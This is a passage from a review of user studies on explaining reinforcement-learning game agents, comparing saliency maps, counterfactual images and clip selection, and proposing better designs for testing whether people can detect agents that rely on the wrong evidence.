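If the best move is worth 10 and the next best 9.8, the gap is only 0.2, so the moment is unlikely to appear. The program also avoided moments that looked too similar to each other.

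About half of each group saw the clips with saliency maps drawn in green. The maps came from a version of relevance propagation that highlights smaller areas than usual, because in the upper convolutional layers each neuron passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most.

In one task, participants selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent and described its strategy. In another, they chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average game score, so guessing would be right half the time.

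| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Clips of important moments significantly raised the object score with or without maps, and helped people without maps choose the better agent. The maps did not significantly improve any of these results, although they may have helped people who saw random clips choose the better agent (p = 0.062).

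With random clips, the maps may have made people worse at picking the important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and report p = 0.965. A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035, which is weak evidence given how many comparisons they made.

The results were more encouraging when people described the agents' strategies. Among participants shown important moments, the average score was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants who wrote that the agent focused on the area around Pac-Man. The researchers gave a point for this answer for every agent, but they acknowledge that they had no ground truth about the agents' reasoning. Participants could have earned the point by describing the green patch on the map, whether or not the map was faithful.

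In a parameter randomisation check, these maps depended on the network's learned weights, but not enough on the last layers, and they didn't distinguish well between actions. The weak results may therefore be due as much to the maps as to the people reading them.

In pilot studies, a few people misread the saliency maps. They thought an agent was good when its saliency was spread over many places, because it seemed to be considering more information. The researchers believe such an agent hadn't learned what was important. In the main study, fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their choice of objects mentioned the maps. Participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each condition.

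Choosing clips by action value could also hide a flaw. An agent that placed no value on the coin in CoinRun would have little preference between collecting it and running past, so a summary of important moments would probably omit that choice. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead selects moments when two agents would choose different actions. Such a summary would be more likely to include the coin if the other agent valued it.

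### An agent that could not see its own ship

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that, unlike those in these two studies, was designed to look sound while relying on the wrong evidence. It played Space Invaders with the part of the screen containing its own ship masked, so it couldn't see where it was. It eventually scored about as well as a normal agent, and the researchers say that people couldn't tell from watching the two agents play which one was flawed.

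Hiding other things from the agent had made the flaw too obvious or the agent too weak. An agent that saw half the screen played only in that half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. An agent that couldn't see the barriers learned where they were. The researchers could not train a good agent that couldn't see the enemies.

Participants had to use counterfactual explanations to help them say which of two agents was flawed. These explanations show what would have to change in the input for the agent to act differently. Saulières notes that researchers have used them relatively little in reinforcement learning. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots when shown the original screen, but moves right instead when an enemy is missing.

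To create these images, Olson and colleagues start from the agent's internal summary of the screen, $A(s)$, and compress it with a network $E_w$. They then search for a nearby point $z_w$ that makes a different action $a'$ more likely:

$$\min_{z_w}\;\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert_2^2+\log\big(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\big).$$

The network $D_w$ turns the point back into an internal summary, and $\pi$ gives the probability of the new action. The left-hand term keeps the change small, and the right-hand term falls as the new action becomes more likely. A separate generator network then uses a description of the original screen to draw a game screen that matches the new action probabilities. Training removes clues about the agent's action from this description as far as possible. The researchers highlight the differences between the two screens in colour, and the result looks much like a saliency map.

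One group of participants saw these generated images. Another saw real screens from 25 million steps of recorded play, chosen because the agent had taken the other action and its internal summary was as similar as possible to that for the original screen. All participants also saw the agents without explanations. People identified the flawed agent more effectively with the generated images than with the real screens or no explanation.

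This is a better test of flaw detection than asking people to describe an agent, because the right answer was certain and the agents' scores didn't reveal it. But the researchers used a different generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images easier to see, so some of the benefit may have come from that setting. Using the same setting for both agents, or several settings for each, would have made the comparison fairer.

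The generator also learns which screens go with which actions, which may not be what causes the actions. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at the same height, so a generator trained on normal play would probably move both at once, and the image wouldn't show which of them the agent follows. Running the agent on the generated image would at least show whether it chooses the new action. Olson and colleagues reject the probability of that action as a measure of quality, since it can be high for images that look nothing like the game. The probability could still help rule out bad explanations, because an image that doesn't lead to the new action can't explain why the agent would take it.

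The study had no saliency-map condition, so it can't show that counterfactual images work better than saliency maps. The blind agent would suit such a comparison well. Its mask stops the ship's pixels from affecting its choices, so any saliency they receive is wrong. Perturbing the full screen before applying the mask would correctly give those pixels zero saliency. Relevance propagation might give them some if it uses the squared-weight rule, which can highlight black areas. Even with a correct map, users would have to notice that the ship was not highlighted and know that the agent should be using it.

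A later study of counterfactual images, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), used Pac-Man agents with different priorities. Participants had to identify what mattered to each agent and compare the agents. They received the point for Pac-Man whether or not they selected him, which avoids rewarding people for a choice they might have copied from an explanation. The correct answers in the comparison came from the agents' average scores and survival times, which don't show whether an agent acts for the right reasons. The two measures can also favour different agents. The agent that avoided ghosts averaged 944 points and 6,490 steps of survival, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts averaged 2,036 points and 708 steps.

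### What the participants had to get right

Zuo and colleagues also showed 63 people nine decisions from Super Mario Bros, Enduro and Seaquest, together with VisionMask's maps, and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agents. More than 89% said yes. The researchers claim that the maps help users "calibrate appropriate trust", but this study couldn't test that because it had no flawed agent, no condition without maps and no question with a right answer.

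People's satisfaction with an explanation may not reflect how well they perform with it. In the Pac-Man study by Huber and colleagues, adding saliency maps to random clips halved the object score, but satisfaction in the same task hardly changed, from 3.17 out of 5 to 3.12.

The table compares the main outcome measures. The last column concerns an agent that plays well but relies on the wrong evidence.

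| Study | Participants' task | Source of the right answer | Could it show that people found the wrong reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Describe how the agent decides | Researchers' scoring guide | Yes, if the guide includes the flaw |
| Anderson and colleagues | Predict the next attack | The agent's actual choice | Only if the flaw affects that choice |
| Huber and colleagues | Choose the better player | Average game score | No |
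| *I Don't Think So* | Say which trait is stronger in an agent | The agents' reward functions | Not reliably |
| Olson and colleagues | Choose the flawed agent | The known mask | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | Say whether the maps helped | None | No |

Game score is an especially poor guide to the reasons behind an agent's decisions. The overfit Atari agents that copied hidden hints played as well as the control agents, so a participant who noticed the hints and rejected the overfit agent could be marked wrong if answers were graded by score. A reward function can be misleading too. The CoinRun agents earned reward only for the coin, but they had learned to run to the end of the level. A participant who recognised this would be marked wrong if the answer key came from the reward.

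Asking people to choose the flawed agent from a pair avoids these problems but makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants know that one agent is flawed and can compare the two. Someone who inspects a single agent before using it has no second agent to compare it with and may never suspect that anything is wrong.

### Measuring detection and false accusations

A good study would show people one agent at a time and ask whether it is flawed, without telling them how many flawed agents to expect. It should include agents known to be flawed and sound control agents with similar scores. Asking people to identify the flaw would also help, since they could correctly call an agent flawed but for the wrong reason.

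The researchers would then need to record how often people reject flawed agents and how often they wrongly reject sound ones. Suppose that without maps, people reject 30% of the flawed agents and 20% of the sound ones, and that with maps, they reject 70% and 60%. Detection has more than doubled, but the gap between the rates is still 10 percentage points, so the maps have mainly made people more suspicious.

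Wrongly rejecting sound agents matters even more when flaws are rare. If 10 agents in 100 are flawed, and people using maps reject 80% of the flawed agents and 30% of the sound ones, they will reject 8 flawed agents and 27 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of the agents they reject will be sound. Rejection rates like these can't be calculated from the median ratings in the study of dog classifiers with planted tags.

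A separate group should watch the same clips without maps, for the same length of time. The survey of 31 students couldn't separate the effect of the maps from that of a second viewing. Another group could see maps made for a different agent. If that group detected flaws just as well, the benefit of the maps would have little to do with the agent they were supposed to explain. Paying people for correct answers, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) did with a bonus of 30 cents per Pac-Man agent, would discourage them from simply choosing the answer they think the researchers want.

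The study would also need many agents, because one flawed agent may differ from one sound agent in ways unrelated to the flaw. Pong would be a practical choice, and agents trained against the opponent that stops would serve as controls. Participants would see only normal play, where the flaw is hard to spot. The researchers would already know from altered games which agents participants should reject.
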